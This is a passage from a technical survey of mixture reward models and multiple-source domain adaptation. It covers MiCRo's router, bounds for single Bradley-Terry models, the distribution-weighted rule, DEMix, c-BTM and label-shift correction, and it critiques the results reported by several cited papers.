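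To test whether the heads had recovered the attributes, the evaluation used the best head for each one. These heads averaged 92.1% accuracy on RPR and 81.1% on HelpSteer2, while a single reward trained on the same data reached 65.9% and 76.3%. This comparison favors the mixture because it uses the test results to choose the best heads. The relative advantage over the best heads of a static mixture, whose weights don't depend on the prompt, was much smaller, at 5.5% and 1.1%. Most of the benefit therefore came from having several heads rather than from prompt-dependent weights.

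### Retraining the router with 50 examples per attribute

After this training, the router has no information about which criterion applies to a comparison. Shen and colleagues therefore retrain it, keeping the heads fixed, on 50 examples per attribute (450 for RPR's nine attributes and 250 for HelpSteer2's five). Each example has a written criterion before the prompt, such as RPR's "Provides clear and easy-to-follow instructions for implementing the design."

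For each example, the method computes target weights from the heads' success on the known label and then trains the router to output them. If head k gave the observed choice probability p_k, and c is the criterion, the target is

$$\omega_k \propto f_k(x,c)\; p_k^{\,1/\tau}.$$

This is the Hedge algorithm, which shifts weight towards the experts that have predicted best. With τ = 1, the target would be the ordinary responsibility. Shen and colleagues use 0.001 for HelpSteer2 and 0.0001 for RPR. These values raise each probability to the power of 1,000 and 10,000 respectively. At 0.001, a head that gave the right answer a probability of 0.60 gets about 20 million times the weight of one that gave it 0.59, if the two started with equal weight. Each target in effect puts all its weight on one head, which often predicted only slightly better than the others, and the router has to average out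 the resulting noise over the 50 examples.

Accuracy with the retrained router was 82.2% on RPR and 78.3% on HelpSteer2. The best heads for RPR's attributes averaged 92.1%, so the router's choice of weights lost about ten points. On creativity, the best head reached 90%, but the router reached 63% with 50 examples and 67% with 150, slightly below the single reward's 68%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the router reached 84.4% on RPR and a single reward reached 62.2%, but the gap on HelpSteer2 was much smaller, at 75.6% to 74.7%.

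### How much of the error comes from using a single model

Shen and colleagues call the error in their lower bound for a single Bradley-Terry model irreducible. The bound assumes that every type has probability at least ρ for every prompt. For any reward function r, the cross-entropy loss then satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}(r) \;\ge\; 2\rho K\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_k(\bar p_k)\big] + H,$$

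where p̄_k is type k's average probability of preferring one reply over the other, and H is the randomness that remains in the labels once the type is known.

Suppose the model predicts q for a given pair of replies, and the true probability for a person of type k is p_k. The extra loss for that person is at least 2(p_k − q)². Averaged over types, the extra loss is at least 2ρ times the sum of these squares, and that sum is at least K times the variance of the p_k for any q.

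The bound holds for any q that is the same for every type, whether or not q has the Bradley-Terry form, so it also applies to a mixture that has no information about the type.

The published bound also has a technical weakness, because it averages each type's probabilities over pairs of replies before taking the variance. If the two replies are independent samples in random order, as in the paper's set-up, that average is one half for every type, so the variance is zero. Taking the variance for each pair before averaging gives a useful bound by the same argument. In the earlier two-reply example with types A and B, the corrected bound is 0.15 above the loss with a known type, while the true gap is 0.24.

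A single model does have some error of its own, as in the earlier three-reply example. If all three pairs are equally common, the best single Bradley-Terry model has an average loss only 0.006 higher than the true mixture with fixed weights. Learning each person's type would lower the mixture's loss by another 0.32, so about 98% of the single model's supposedly irreducible error in this example comes from not knowing the type.

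The part due to the single model can be larger in other data. Chawla and colleagues tested whether language models' choices could come from any single set of scores plus random noise, not necessarily of the Bradley-Terry kind. Under any such model, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and as often as B beats C. In nearly all combinations of language model and task, the choices broke this rule more than sampling error could explain. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, for example, one language model chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete. A mixture can reproduce such a cycle without any information about the type, and their mixture predicted held-out choices better than a single model.

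Chakraborty and colleagues prove a related result, that a shared reward is further from a group's own reward when the group is more distinctive or makes up a smaller share of the population.

### The cross-dataset test

To test transfer, Shen and colleagues used two training sets, HelpSteer2 and preference-700K, and measured accuracy on RPR. Preference-700K pools comparisons from eight public datasets.

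| Training data | Single reward | Static mixture | Mixture with router |
|---|---|---|---|
| preference-700K | 0.800 | 0.790 | 0.811 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.775 | 0.784 | 0.813 |

They call this the "unseen user setting", but RPR has no users. Each comparison comes with a written criterion instead. GPT-4 Turbo generated the data, although Shen and colleagues describe the labels as human. Pitis and colleagues designed the dataset so that each preference between two replies reverses under some other criterion. They also aimed for labels that people would agree with, which they say made the right answer rather easy to find once the criterion is known.

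It is not entirely clear what RPR data, if any, the router was trained on before the test. Shen and colleagues state that the 50 examples per attribute come from the training data. For HelpSteer2, the criteria are fixed sentences, one for each attribute, so a router retrained on them would have had no RPR data. Shen and colleagues do not name a source of criteria for preference-700K. If the examples came from RPR's training split, the preference-700K router had already been trained on all nine attributes. In both cases, the RPR criterion precedes each test prompt, so the router receives a description of what the supposed user wants, which an ordinary prompt from a new user would not include.

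The single rewards probably benefit from the criterion too. A model that ignored the criterion would be right half the time on a complete set of reversed pairs. The single rewards scored around 80%, so either they also responded to the criterion in the prompt or the test pairs are unbalanced. If they did respond to it, the table compares two ways of using a stated preference.

The margins are small. With only 699 test pairs, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the router's one-point gain with preference-700K is about seven pairs. The printed figures also contain errors. The HelpSteer2 router's average is printed as 0.813, but its nine attribute accuracies average 0.804, about what a single reward achieves with preference-700K. The average for an ensemble of heads trained with equal weights is printed as 0.801 for preference-700K, but its attribute accuracies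 average 0.810, level with the router.

A more serious problem is that the static mixture trained on HelpSteer2 has exactly the same accuracy on all nine attributes as the one supposedly trained on RPR, so one of the two rows must be wrong. In the 8B experiment, a static mixture trained on RPR scored 60.6%, far below the 78% in both rows, which suggests that the HelpSteer2 row is correct. If so, retraining the router raised accuracy by about two points with HelpSteer2 as the training set. This is modest evidence that a router can generalize to new criteria when someone writes them down.

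### Choosing the number of components

Adding components never worsens the best possible fit to the training data. In the four-user example, replacing one shared probability with two components raises the log likelihood from −11.1 to −8.8, but four users with the same mild preferences could have produced a similar improvement by chance. A safer way to choose K is to fit mixtures with several values of K and compare their predictions for users left out of the fit.

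More components also make the weights harder to estimate. Pitis and colleagues derive a bound that shows the trade-off. They average rewards, not probabilities, over a set of contexts z, which play the part of components here. If Δ is the true reward difference between two replies and hats mark estimates, then

$$|\Delta-\hat\Delta| \;\le\; \sum_z p(z\mid x)\,|\Delta_z-\hat\Delta_z| \;+\; \sum_z |\hat\Delta_z|\,|p(z\mid x)-\hat p(z\mid x)|.$$

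The left-hand sum is the error within each context, and the right-hand sum is the error in the weights. If there is only one context, the weights are trivially correct, but the same reward has to be used for everyone. Very narrow contexts make each reward easy to predict, but then it is hard to find out which context applies.

MiCRo's results fit this pattern. On RPR, five heads were too few to capture the variety of criteria. As K increased, the accuracy of the best heads levelled off, but the router needed more labelled examples to find the right ones. The developer should therefore choose K with the router or adaptation method in place, because choosing it by the accuracy of the best heads alone will favour a K that is too large.

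Bayesian methods estimate K along with the other parameters. *Modeling Preferences* puts a prior on the number of components. Chawla and colleagues use a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows many components but favours concentrating the weight on a few. They measure the effective number of components as the exponential of the entropy of the weights, so weights of 0.7 and 0.3 count as 1.84 components. They estimated 2.57 effective components for human choices in the runaway-car dilemmas and 4.89 for one language model. The interval around 4.89 was very narrow, but it probably overstates the certainty, because recovery deteriorated at five components in their simulations.

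This measure can't detect duplicates. Ten identical heads with equal weights count as ten components, and MiCRo's regulariser pushes the weights towards equality. Shen and colleagues report that redundant heads tend to receive low weights, and suggest merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated on held-out data. Correlation is better for identifying duplicates because it compares the heads' predictions.

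### Components that track style or topic

MiCRo's ten RPR heads look much less varied when we compare their accuracies. Six are 71% to 95% accurate on creativity, storytelling and linguistic creativity, but below 35% on scientific rigour and factual accuracy. Three others show the opposite pattern, and only one does reasonably well on most attributes. The heads seem to have learned mainly one contrast, between plain factual writing and imaginative writing, which is closer to two styles than to ten kinds of user. The five HelpSteer2 heads also differ by criterion, with two best at predicting complexity and verbosity and the other three at helpfulness and correctness.

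If the router takes the prompt as input, the components can also end up corresponding to topics. Suppose everyone wants short answers to coding questions and long answers about travel, and each component's reward depends only on length. The best fit will have one component that rewards short replies, one that rewards long replies, and a router that chooses between them by topic. This mixture will predict well, even though the users don't differ. But if a newcomer compares three pairs of coding answers and prefers the shorter one each time, a method that treats the components as types of people will raise the newcomer's weight on "short" and then wrongly recommend short travel advice.

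A mixture can be more accurate than a single reward without its components capturing differences between users. On RewardBench, a benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning questions, MiCRo's mixture scored 88.7% and the single reward 87.4%. Each comparison has one accepted answer, so differences between users can't explain the improvement, but heads that specialise in different kinds of question could.

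With rater identifiers, the developer can check whether the components are types of people or topics. The developer computes each rater's responsibilities twice, once from their labels on coding questions and once from their labels on travel questions. If the components are types of people, raters who lean towards a component on one topic should lean towards it on the other. If they are topics, nearly all raters will lean towards the same component on coding and towards a different one on travel. This check isn't possible for MiCRo because its training examples contain only a prompt and two replies.

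## Setting the weights from the input alone

MiCRo's router learns to turn a prompt into mixture weights. An older method estimates how likely each known source is to produce the input and gives likelier sources more weight. Its mixture components are usually predictors, one for each known source.

### Why fixed weights fail

Suppose source 1 contains only the input a, whose label is 1, and source 2 contains only the input b, whose label is 0. Predictor 1 always outputs 1 and predictor 2 always outputs 0, so each is perfect on its own source. A new domain contains a and b equally often. A fixed average with weight w on predictor 1 outputs w for both inputs, so its absolute error is 1 − w on a and w on b, and its mean error is 0.5 for any w. If the weights instead depend on which source could have produced the input, predictor 1 gets all the weight on a, predictor 2 gets all the weight on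 b, and the error is zero.

In *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018) use the same construction to show that no fixed average guarantees a squared error below 0.25, and they extend it to log loss. If each of p sources has a single input and its own label, every fixed average has a log loss of at least ln p on some mixture of the sources. For ten sources, this bound is about 2.3, which is the loss from assigning equal probability to all ten labels.

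### The distribution-weighted rule

Let Q_k(x) be the probability that source k produces the input x, and let h_k be the predictor for that source. The parameters z_k are non-negative and sum to one. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, combine the predictors as follows:

$$h_z(x) = \sum_{k} \frac{z_k\,Q_k(x)}{\sum_j z_j\,Q_j(x)}\; h_k(x).$$

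If the sources make up shares z_k of the data, then by Bayes' rule the fraction is the probability that x came from source k. The rule is therefore the marginalising formula when only x is known about the newcomer. Adding a small constant to every source's probability prevents division by zero.

Mansour and colleagues had proved a guarantee for this rule in earlier work. If each predictor has an expected loss of at most ε on its own source, then for any δ > 0 there is a single choice of z for which the combined predictor has a loss of at most ε + δ on every mixture of the sources, so the developer doesn't need to know the mixture's proportions.

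The guarantee assumes that the new domain is a mixture of the known sources and that the developer knows each Q_k. A weaker bound covers domains that are not such mixtures. The loss must be bounded, non-negative and convex. Convexity means that the loss of the average of several predictions is never higher than the average of their losses. Absolute error between numbers in a fixed range meets all three conditions.

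The last assumption is that every source labels a given input in the same way. The predictors then differ only because each has learned from different inputs, as when one hospital sees mostly children and another mostly old people. This assumption is the hardest to accept for preferences, because users can want different replies to the same prompt.

### Why one choice of parameters is enough

We can see how the proof works by letting the two sources overlap. Source 1 now produces *a* 90% of the time and *b* 10%, while source 2 produces *a* 20% of the time and *b* 80%. The labels and predictors are unchanged, so predictor 1 is wrong on 10% of its own source and predictor 2 on 20% of its own, which makes ε = 0.2.

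Suppose first that the new domain contains the sources in the proportions z. Because the loss is convex, the rule's loss on an input is at most the weighted average of the predictors' losses on that input. The weights are the probabilities that the input came from each source, so averaging over the whole domain counts each predictor's loss only on inputs from its own source. The rule's loss over the domain is therefore at most the z-weighted average of the predictors' losses on their own sources, which is at most ε.

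The other step is to choose z so that the rule does about equally well on every source. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous procedure that takes any z and shifts weight towards the sources where the rule's loss is above average leaves at least one z unchanged. At that z, no source has a loss noticeably above the average, because the procedure would have raised its weight. The average is at most about ε, so the loss on each source is too. The loss on any other mixture is an average of the losses on the sources, so it has the same limit.

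In the example, the balancing values are z = 4/7 and 3/7. The rule then outputs 6/7 for a and 1/7 for b, an error of 0.14 on both inputs and therefore on every mixture. Any fixed average has an error of at least 0.5 on one of the sources. These values of z are chosen to protect against all possible proportions, not to estimate what the new domain contains. A developer who knew the true proportions could use those as z instead.

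### Finding the parameters in practice

Brouwer's theorem shows that a suitable z exists but not how to find it. Hoffman and colleagues search for the z that minimises the largest gap between the loss on one source and the z-weighted average loss. They write this gap as the difference of two convex functions, for which a standard algorithm exists. The algorithm can stop at a local solution, but the smallest possible gap is close to zero, so comparing the final gap with zero shows whether the search has succeeded. The algorithm needs some labelled examples from each known source but none from the new domain.

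The distributions Q_k also have to come from data. For product reviews, Hoffman and colleagues estimated them with bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it. For images, they used kernel density estimates on a neural network's features. The estimates can be rough because the rule uses them only to compare the sources with each other.

The review dataset had 2,000 reviews in each of four categories (books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods), with the reviewer's rating as the label. On a mixture of all four, the rule had a mean squared error of 1.61, compared with 1.74 for equal weights and 1.91 for the best single predictor. An older adaptation method had an error of 1.82, even with unlabelled reviews from the target mixture. On each single category, the rule did as well as the predictor trained on that category.

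The difference was larger for recognising digits. The sources were photographs of house numbers and two collections of handwritten digits, and the search for z used 200 labelled images from each. Average accuracy over seven test sets, one for each combination of the sources, was 94.7% for the rule and 84.0% for equal weights. A single network trained on all the data reached 94.6%. The rule therefore adds little accuracy if a developer can pool the data, but it is valuable when the owners of the data will share only their predictors and density estimates.

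These conditions favour the rule. A colour photograph of a house number looks very different from a scanned handwritten digit, so the input is almost always enough to identify its source. The labels also mean the same thing in every collection.

### Sources that label the same input differently

Hoffman and colleagues extend the theory to sources with different labelling rules. For a new domain whose inputs are a mixture of the sources' inputs, the bound becomes ε_T + δ, where

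$$\epsilon_T = \max_k \Big[\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q_k}\, d_\alpha\big(P_T(\cdot|x)\,\|\,P_k(\cdot|x)\big)^{\alpha-1}\Big]^{1/\alpha} \epsilon^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha} M^{1/\alpha}.$$

Here M is the largest possible loss, α is any number above 1, and P_T and P_k are the label probabilities in the new domain and in source k. The quantity d_α is the exponential of the Rényi divergence. It equals 1 when P_T and P_k are the same and grows as the difference between them increases. If P_k matches P_T for every source, a large α brings ε_T close to ε, which recovers the original guarantee.

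The bound is not very informative when the types really disagree. In the worked example, the two types prefer reply 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. If the new users all belong to type B, then even with both predictors exactly right about their own type, the best choice of α gives a bound of 2.29 on the log loss, compared with a largest possible loss of 2.30.

In the same paper, Hoffman and colleagues prove a bound of ε + δ for classification without assuming anything about how the labelling rules relate, but the bound applies to a rule whose weights depend on the candidate label as well as the input. To score label y, this rule weights source k by z_k times the probability that the source produces x and y together.

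Suppose two users send the same prompt, and one always prefers reply 1 while the other always prefers reply 2. When the rule scores a reply, it gives all the weight to the user who prefers that reply, so both replies get a score of 1. The log loss is zero because the correct answer always has a score of 1, but the scores are useless for choosing between the replies. Once they are rescaled to sum to one, each reply has a probability of 0.5 and the loss is ln 2. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that, more generally, the rescaled rule can have a loss of ln p with p sources, which is no better than a fixed average in the worst case.

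### Weights from the text so far

A language model assigns a probability to any text, so it can serve as both the predictor and the estimate of Q_k. *DEMIX Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) uses this in a model called DEMix, trained on eight kinds of English text, including court opinions, medical papers, Reddit comments and product reviews. Each kind has its own "expert", a separate copy of the network's feedforward layers, while the remaining layers are shared. During training, each text's origin is known and determines which expert is used.

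When the origin is unknown, the model computes a weight for each expert from the text it has read so far:

$$p(k \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{p(k)\;p(\text{text so far} \mid k)}{\sum_j p(j)\;p(\text{text so far} \mid j)}.$$

It then mixes the experts' outputs with these weights and repeats the calculation as it reads on. Small differences add up quickly. If two experts start with equal weights and one typically gives each token (a word or part of a word) a 10% higher probability than the other, its weight is 1.6 times the other's after five tokens and 117 times after fifty. The method can therefore clearly identify the domain of a long document but not of a five-word prompt.

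The DEMix paper tests three versions of the prior p(k). The uniform prior gives every expert the same probability and is the only one of the three that uses nothing beyond the current passage. The updating prior is a moving average of the weights computed for earlier passages in the same test set. The cached prior comes from 100 passages of the new domain (about 100,000 tokens) that the model processes before the test.

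The table gives the average perplexity on eight unseen domains, such as tweets, computer code and commercial contracts. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token, so lower is better. The two columns are for the smallest and largest models, measured by parameters per processor.

| Method | 125 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model, equal data from each domain | 25.3 | 17.1 |
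| Best single expert for each test domain | 28.8 | 21.1 |
| Equal weights | 27.2 | 20.1 |
| Weights from the text, uniform prior | 24.5 | 18.7 |
| Weights from the text, updating prior | 21.9 | 17.1 |
| Weights from the text, cached prior | 21.4 | 17.0 |

Setting the weights from the text worked clearly better than using equal weights or any single expert. However, with the uniform prior, the mixture beat the shared model only at the smallest size. At the largest size, it matched the shared model only when it also used information from other passages. DEMix also has more total parameters than the shared model (7.0 billion against 1.3 billion at the largest size), although training takes about the same time.

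For Reddit comments, about 80% of the weight went to the Reddit expert and most of the rest to the experts on general web pages and news. For commercial contracts, most of the weight went to the web-page expert, even though another expert had learned from millions of court opinions, which are also legal texts. The weights depend only on which expert predicts the words best.

### Weights from distances to known domains

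Computing the weights in this way requires running every expert on the text. A cheaper approach represents the input as a point and measures how far it lies from each known domain. Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, do this in a method called c-BTM. It also removes the need for domain labels. The method represents each document by its word frequencies, groups similar documents into clusters of equal size, and trains a separate language model on each cluster. If d_k is the distance from the current text to the centre of cluster k, the weights are

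$$p(k \mid \text{text so far}) \propto e^{-d_k^2/T}.$$

The temperature T controls how strongly the weights favour the nearest cluster. Gururangan and colleagues mostly used T = 0.1. At that setting, a cluster with a squared distance of 0.5 gets 7.4 times the weight of one with a squared distance of 0.7. The method can also keep only the nearest few clusters and rescale their weights.

With the same training computation, several clusters always gave lower perplexity than one. For web text, 16 clusters worked best with the most training computation, and using only the nearest two or four experts worked about as well as using all. The test texts came from the same collections as the training texts, so these results don't show how well the method works in a new domain.

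Six classification tasks come closer to such a test. Each prompt contained eight labelled examples, followed by a new text to classify. Average accuracy was 69.9% with all 16 experts, 68.8% with the nearest four and 65.4% with the nearest one. A single model of the same size as one expert reached 66.2%. Gururangan and colleagues write that the nearest expert usually beats this single model, but in their results it does so on only two of the six tasks.

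They also found that choosing experts by their performance on the eight labelled examples worked better than choosing them by cluster. A text's vocabulary indicates its topic, but the topic may not determine which expert is best at the task.

Segu, Tonioni and Tombari (2020), in *Batch Normalization Embeddings for Deep Domain Generalization*, apply the same idea to images. Their network keeps separate normalisation statistics (the means and variances of the activations in each layer) for each training domain, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons. These statistics serve as the domain's location. A new image has its own means and variances, so the method can measure its distance from every known domain. It then weights each domain's prediction by the inverse of that distance. If the distances are 1, 2 and 4, the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Segu and colleagues report higher accuracy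 than earlier methods on three image benchmarks.

Neither kind of distance is a true probability that the domain produced the input. Distances don't account for how common each domain is, and the guarantee for the distribution-weighted rule doesn't apply to them. But they are easier to compute than probabilities when the inputs are images or long texts, and the results suggest that a rough measure of similarity is often enough.

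### Latent domains in text classification

When the training data have no domain labels, a model can learn the domains and the weights together, as MiCRo does. Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2019) compared two ways of doing this in *Semi-supervised Stochastic Multi-Domain Learning using Variational Inference*. They trained models to classify product reviews as positive or negative, using nine product categories for training and four others (books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods) for testing.

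The discrete version is an ordinary mixture with a router. In the continuous version, the text determines a Dirichlet distribution over sets of weights. The model draws one set and uses it to blend the internal representations of the text before making a single prediction. A review can therefore combine features of several domains, whereas the discrete version treats each review as belonging to one domain and averages over the uncertainty about which one.

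| Method | Accuracy on the four new categories |
|---|---|
| One shared network | 79.3% |
| Larger shared network | 79.8% |
| Discrete mixture | 78.4% |
| Continuous weights (Dirichlet) | 82.3% |

The discrete mixture did slightly worse than a single shared network. It again came last in a separate test on identifying the language of a text. When all were trained without domain labels, it scored 90.6%, against 93.4% for the larger shared network and 94.9% for the continuous version. Li, Baldwin and Cohn suggest that a discrete mixture needs many components to separate the data cleanly. When the boundaries between domains are unclear, the weights are uncertain and the mixture behaves like a plain average.

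It isn't clear that the continuous version succeeded by recognising domains. Simple classifiers trained on its weights predicted the domain better than chance, but they predicted the sentiment more successfully, so the weights apparently already contained some information about the sentiment. A version trained on reviews without domain labels was also nearly as accurate, at 82.0%. The researchers tuned their models on labelled reviews from the four test categories, so those categories were not entirely new.

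### When the input does not reveal the source

If two types of user send the same prompts equally often, Q_k(x) is the same for both and cancels out of the distribution-weighted rule. The weights then equal z for every prompt. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2017), in *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems*, note that the rule becomes a fixed average when the source distributions coincide. A router such as MiCRo's has the same limitation, because it gives identical prompts identical weights.

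Setting the weights from the prompt helps only slightly when prompts reveal little about the user. In the worked example, a prompt changes the chosen reply only if it lowers the weight on type A below 3/7, which requires type B users to be at least 3.1 times as likely as type A users to write it. Suppose type B users want a religious reply, and 10% of them mention their parish when they write about a loss, compared with 1% of type A users. A prompt that mentions a parish lowers the weight on A from 0.70 to 0.19, which is enough to change the reply, but only 3.7% of all prompts mention one. Using these mentions raises the share of users who get the reply they prefer from 69% to 70.2%, while knowing everyone's type would raise it to 87%.

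Longer prompts help if the writing differs between types. DEMix can distinguish a medical paper from a court opinion after a few sentences because their vocabularies differ, but people who want brief answers may write just like people who want long ones. In that case, even a very long prompt leaves the weights at their initial values.

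## Setting the weights from unlabelled examples of the new domain

The initial weights are usually the components' shares in the training data, which may be wrong for a new country or hospital. The developer can correct them before collecting any labels there, by using a large batch of inputs to estimate how common each type is. This can work even if few inputs identify their writer's type on their own.

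In the earlier example of prompts about a loss, 10% of type B users and 1% of type A users mention their parish, so the overall figure is 3.7%. Suppose the overall figure in a new country is 7.3%. If both types write as they did before, type B must make up 70% of users there, because 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.3%. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error of this estimate is about three percentage points.

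Counting parish mentions changes the weights for every user in the country, including those who never mention a parish. The developer would give 41% of the new users the reply they prefer by keeping reply 1 for everyone, and 59% by switching everyone to reply 2.

### Correcting the weights for new shares

Let p stand for probabilities in the old domain and q for probabilities in the new one. In a latent shift, the shares change from p(k) to q(k), but q(x, y | k) = p(x, y | k). Each type must therefore write the same prompts as before and prefer the same replies, whereas the marginalising formula requires only the same preferences. If type B users in the new country mentioned their parish in only 5% of prompts, the overall figure would be 3.8%, and the developer would conclude that type B makes up 31% of users when the true share is 70%.

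The correction follows from Bayes' rule. In the new domain, q(k | x) = q(k) q(x | k) / q(x). A latent shift allows us to replace q(x | k) with p(x | k), which equals p(k | x) p(x) / p(k). The factor p(x)/q(x) is the same for every component, so it disappears when the weights are rescaled to sum to one:

$$q(k \mid x) = \frac{p(k \mid x)\, q(k)/p(k)}{\sum_j p(j \mid x)\, q(j)/p(j)}.$$

The correction multiplies each old weight by the ratio of the component's new share to its old share, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. When the shares of A and B move from 70/30 to 30/70, the ratios are 0.43 and 2.33. For an input with old weights of 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B, the products are 0.34 and 0.47, which rescale to 0.42 and 0.58. The predicted probability of preferring reply 1 falls from 0.76 to just under 0.50, which changes the chosen reply. If A's old weight was 0.99, its new weight is still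 0.95, so the correction matters most where the input leaves the type uncertain.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues derive this formula and point out that moving to another domain requires only new ratios, with no retraining. The formula is also the distribution-weighted rule with z set to the new domain's true proportions.

### Estimating the new shares without labels

Counting parish mentions is a crude way of classifying users. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows how to use any classifier to estimate how common each label has become in new data, a method called black-box shift estimation. For example, a pneumonia classifier trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease might flag 5% of patients in January. The true rate is probably not 5%, because the classifier makes mistakes. But if the disease looks the same on an X-ray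 as before, the classifier's error rates are also the same, and the developer can use them to calculate the true rate from its output. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues note that the argument works equally well for hidden types.

Suppose a classifier guesses each user's type from the prompt, with these results in the old domain:

| True type | Classified as A | Classified as B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% |
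| B | 30% | 70% |

The classifier assigns 80% of type A users and 30% of other users to A, so when type A makes up 70% of users, it assigns 65% of all users to A. In the new domain, it assigns 45%. If a is the new share of type A and the classifier's rates are unchanged, then 0.8a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.45, so a = 0.30. The true share of type A fell by 40 points, twice the drop in the share the classifier assigned to A.

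Lipton and colleagues set up the equations so that the solution gives the ratios directly:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.56 & 0.09 \\ 0.14 & 0.21 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w_A \\ w_B \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.45 \\ 0.55 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each entry in the matrix is the proportion of old users with a given classification (row) and true type (column). The right-hand side contains the proportions that the classifier assigns to A and B in the new domain. The solution is w_A = 0.43 and w_B = 2.33, the ratios used above.

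Averaging the old weights over the new inputs gives the wrong share for type A, because every old weight depends on the old shares. Users classified as A have an old weight of 0.86 on type A, and users classified as B have 0.40. The average in the new domain is 0.61, about twice the true share.

The classifier can be inaccurate, but its output must depend on the type. In the example, a one-point error in the count causes a two-point error in the estimated share, because the calculation divides by 0.8 − 0.3. If the classifier assigned 55% of type A and 45% of type B to A, the same error in the count would cause a ten-point error in the share. If the two rates were equal, there would be no unique solution. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that inverting the matrix can also amplify even slight errors in the matrix itself.

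The estimate can also be impossible, such as a share of −10% if the classifier assigned only 25% of new users to A. Lipton and colleagues replace negative ratios with zero, and leave all the ratios at one if the matrix is too close to having no inverse. With many classes, a developer can also merge those that the classifier can't separate. A developer could instead choose the mixture weights by matching the whole distribution of inputs, but Mansour, Mohri and colleagues caution in *A Theory of Multiple-Source Adaptation with Limited Target Labeled Data* (2020) that this method has poor theoretical guarantees.

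The matrix is also harder to fill in when the types are hidden. Lipton and colleagues can compare the classifier's output with known labels in the old domain, but nobody has recorded the users' true types. The developer has to use estimated types instead, for example by counting a user with a weight of 0.8 on A as 0.8 of an A and 0.2 of a B. If the fitted components are wrong, the matrix and the correction will be wrong too.

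### Recovering the types from a proxy or several domains

*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) combines the correction with a way of learning the types. Besides inputs and labels, the method requires either a proxy in the training data or inputs from several domains, at least one of which has labels. A proxy is an observed variable that carries noisy information about the type. In one of the paper's examples, family income and the father's occupation are proxies for a child's socioeconomic status.

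The first training stage ignores the labels and learns to predict the proxy s from the input. It does so through a small number of types:

$$p(s \mid x) = \sum_k p(s \mid k)\, p(k \mid x).$$

A neural network, the encoder, computes p(k | x), and a table stores p(s | k). When there are several domains and no proxy, the model instead predicts which domain an input came from. Prashant and colleagues choose the number of types by adding one at a time until predictions of the proxy on held-out data stop improving.

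This works only if the input and the proxy are independent once the type is known, and the rows of the table are linearly independent. The second condition, called the rank assumption, requires at least as many proxy values as types and rules out a type whose proxy distribution is a mixture of the other types' distributions.

Even then, several tables can fit the data. Suppose the proxy is whether someone lives in a city, and 80% of type A and 30% of type B do. The probability that a prompt's writer lives in a city then lies between 0.3 and 0.8, depending on the prompt. A model with one type that always lives in a city and another that never does would fit just as well, because uncertainty about the writer's type could produce any probability in that range.

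We can choose between these explanations by assuming *weak overlap*, which means that each type has a probability of at least η for some input, where η is above one half. If η = 1, some prompts come only from type A and others only from type B, so the observed probabilities reach 0.8 and 0.3, which must be the types' true probabilities. Prashant and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered p(k | x) is at most a constant times (1 − η)/(2η − 1), which is zero when η = 1. To favour the right table, they penalise the largest variance within any row. In the example, the true rows have variances of 0.09 and 0.04, while the rows of the all-or-nothing alternative have a variance of 0.25.

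Prashant and colleagues argue that η approaches 1 as the number of input features grows, provided each new feature adds information about the type. This is plausible for a long document or a detailed patient record, but it fails when types write the same way. Parish mentions alone also don't bring η close to 1. They give type B a weight of at most 0.81 and type A at most 0.72, so η is 0.72 and the factor in the bound is 0.64. Since an error in a probability can't exceed 1, a bound of that size guarantees very little.

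In the second stage, the method trains a predictor, or "expert", for each type. The experts share all their layers except the last, which reduces overfitting when a type is rare. The model averages their predictions using the encoder's weights, now fixed, and training fits this average to the labels. At test time, black-box shift estimation estimates each type's share of the new domain from unlabelled inputs, and the correction adjusts the weights to match. Neither step needs a proxy from the new domain.

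The proof covers the weights but not the experts. If an input has equal weights and 55% of people choose reply 1, the experts could predict 0.9 and 0.2, or both could predict 0.55. Only the input's similarity to others with different weights can distinguish these cases, so which predictions the experts learn depends on how the network generalises. A proxy in the training data would help distinguish them, because people with different proxy values may choose differently on the same input, but the second stage as described uses only inputs and labels.

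### Tests on synthetic and census data

Prashant and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with three types, whose shares changed from 15%, 35% and 50% in training to 70%, 20% and 10% in the test. With a proxy, the method reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 87.0% without its variance penalty and 48.4% for ordinary training. Ordinary training scored low because the data were designed so that one of the three input features makes a positive label more likely for the type that dominates the test but less likely for the other two. A model that learned mostly from those two is therefore often wrong.

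With several domains instead of a proxy, the figures were 81.1% and 46.6%. This comparison is harder to interpret. The method requires the labelled domain to contain every type in the test, and only one of the three training domains does. That domain's shares are 80%, 10% and 10%, close to the test domain's. The shift should therefore have been small for a model trained only on its labels, but ordinary training may have used other data.

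The other tests used American census data. In three tasks, the researchers hid a two-valued variable and changed its shares from 95/5 to 5/95. In the income and address tasks, they trained on mostly Californian domains and tested on one that was 90% Puerto Rican. The table gives accuracy in the new domain.

| Prediction task | Hidden type | Ordinary training | Best of six other methods | Prashant and colleagues' method |
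|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Disability | 67.0% | 70.2% | 70.9% |
| Public health insurance | Age group | 77.6% | 78.0% | 80.9% |
| Commute over 20 minutes | State | 55.2% | 56.2% | 65.8% |
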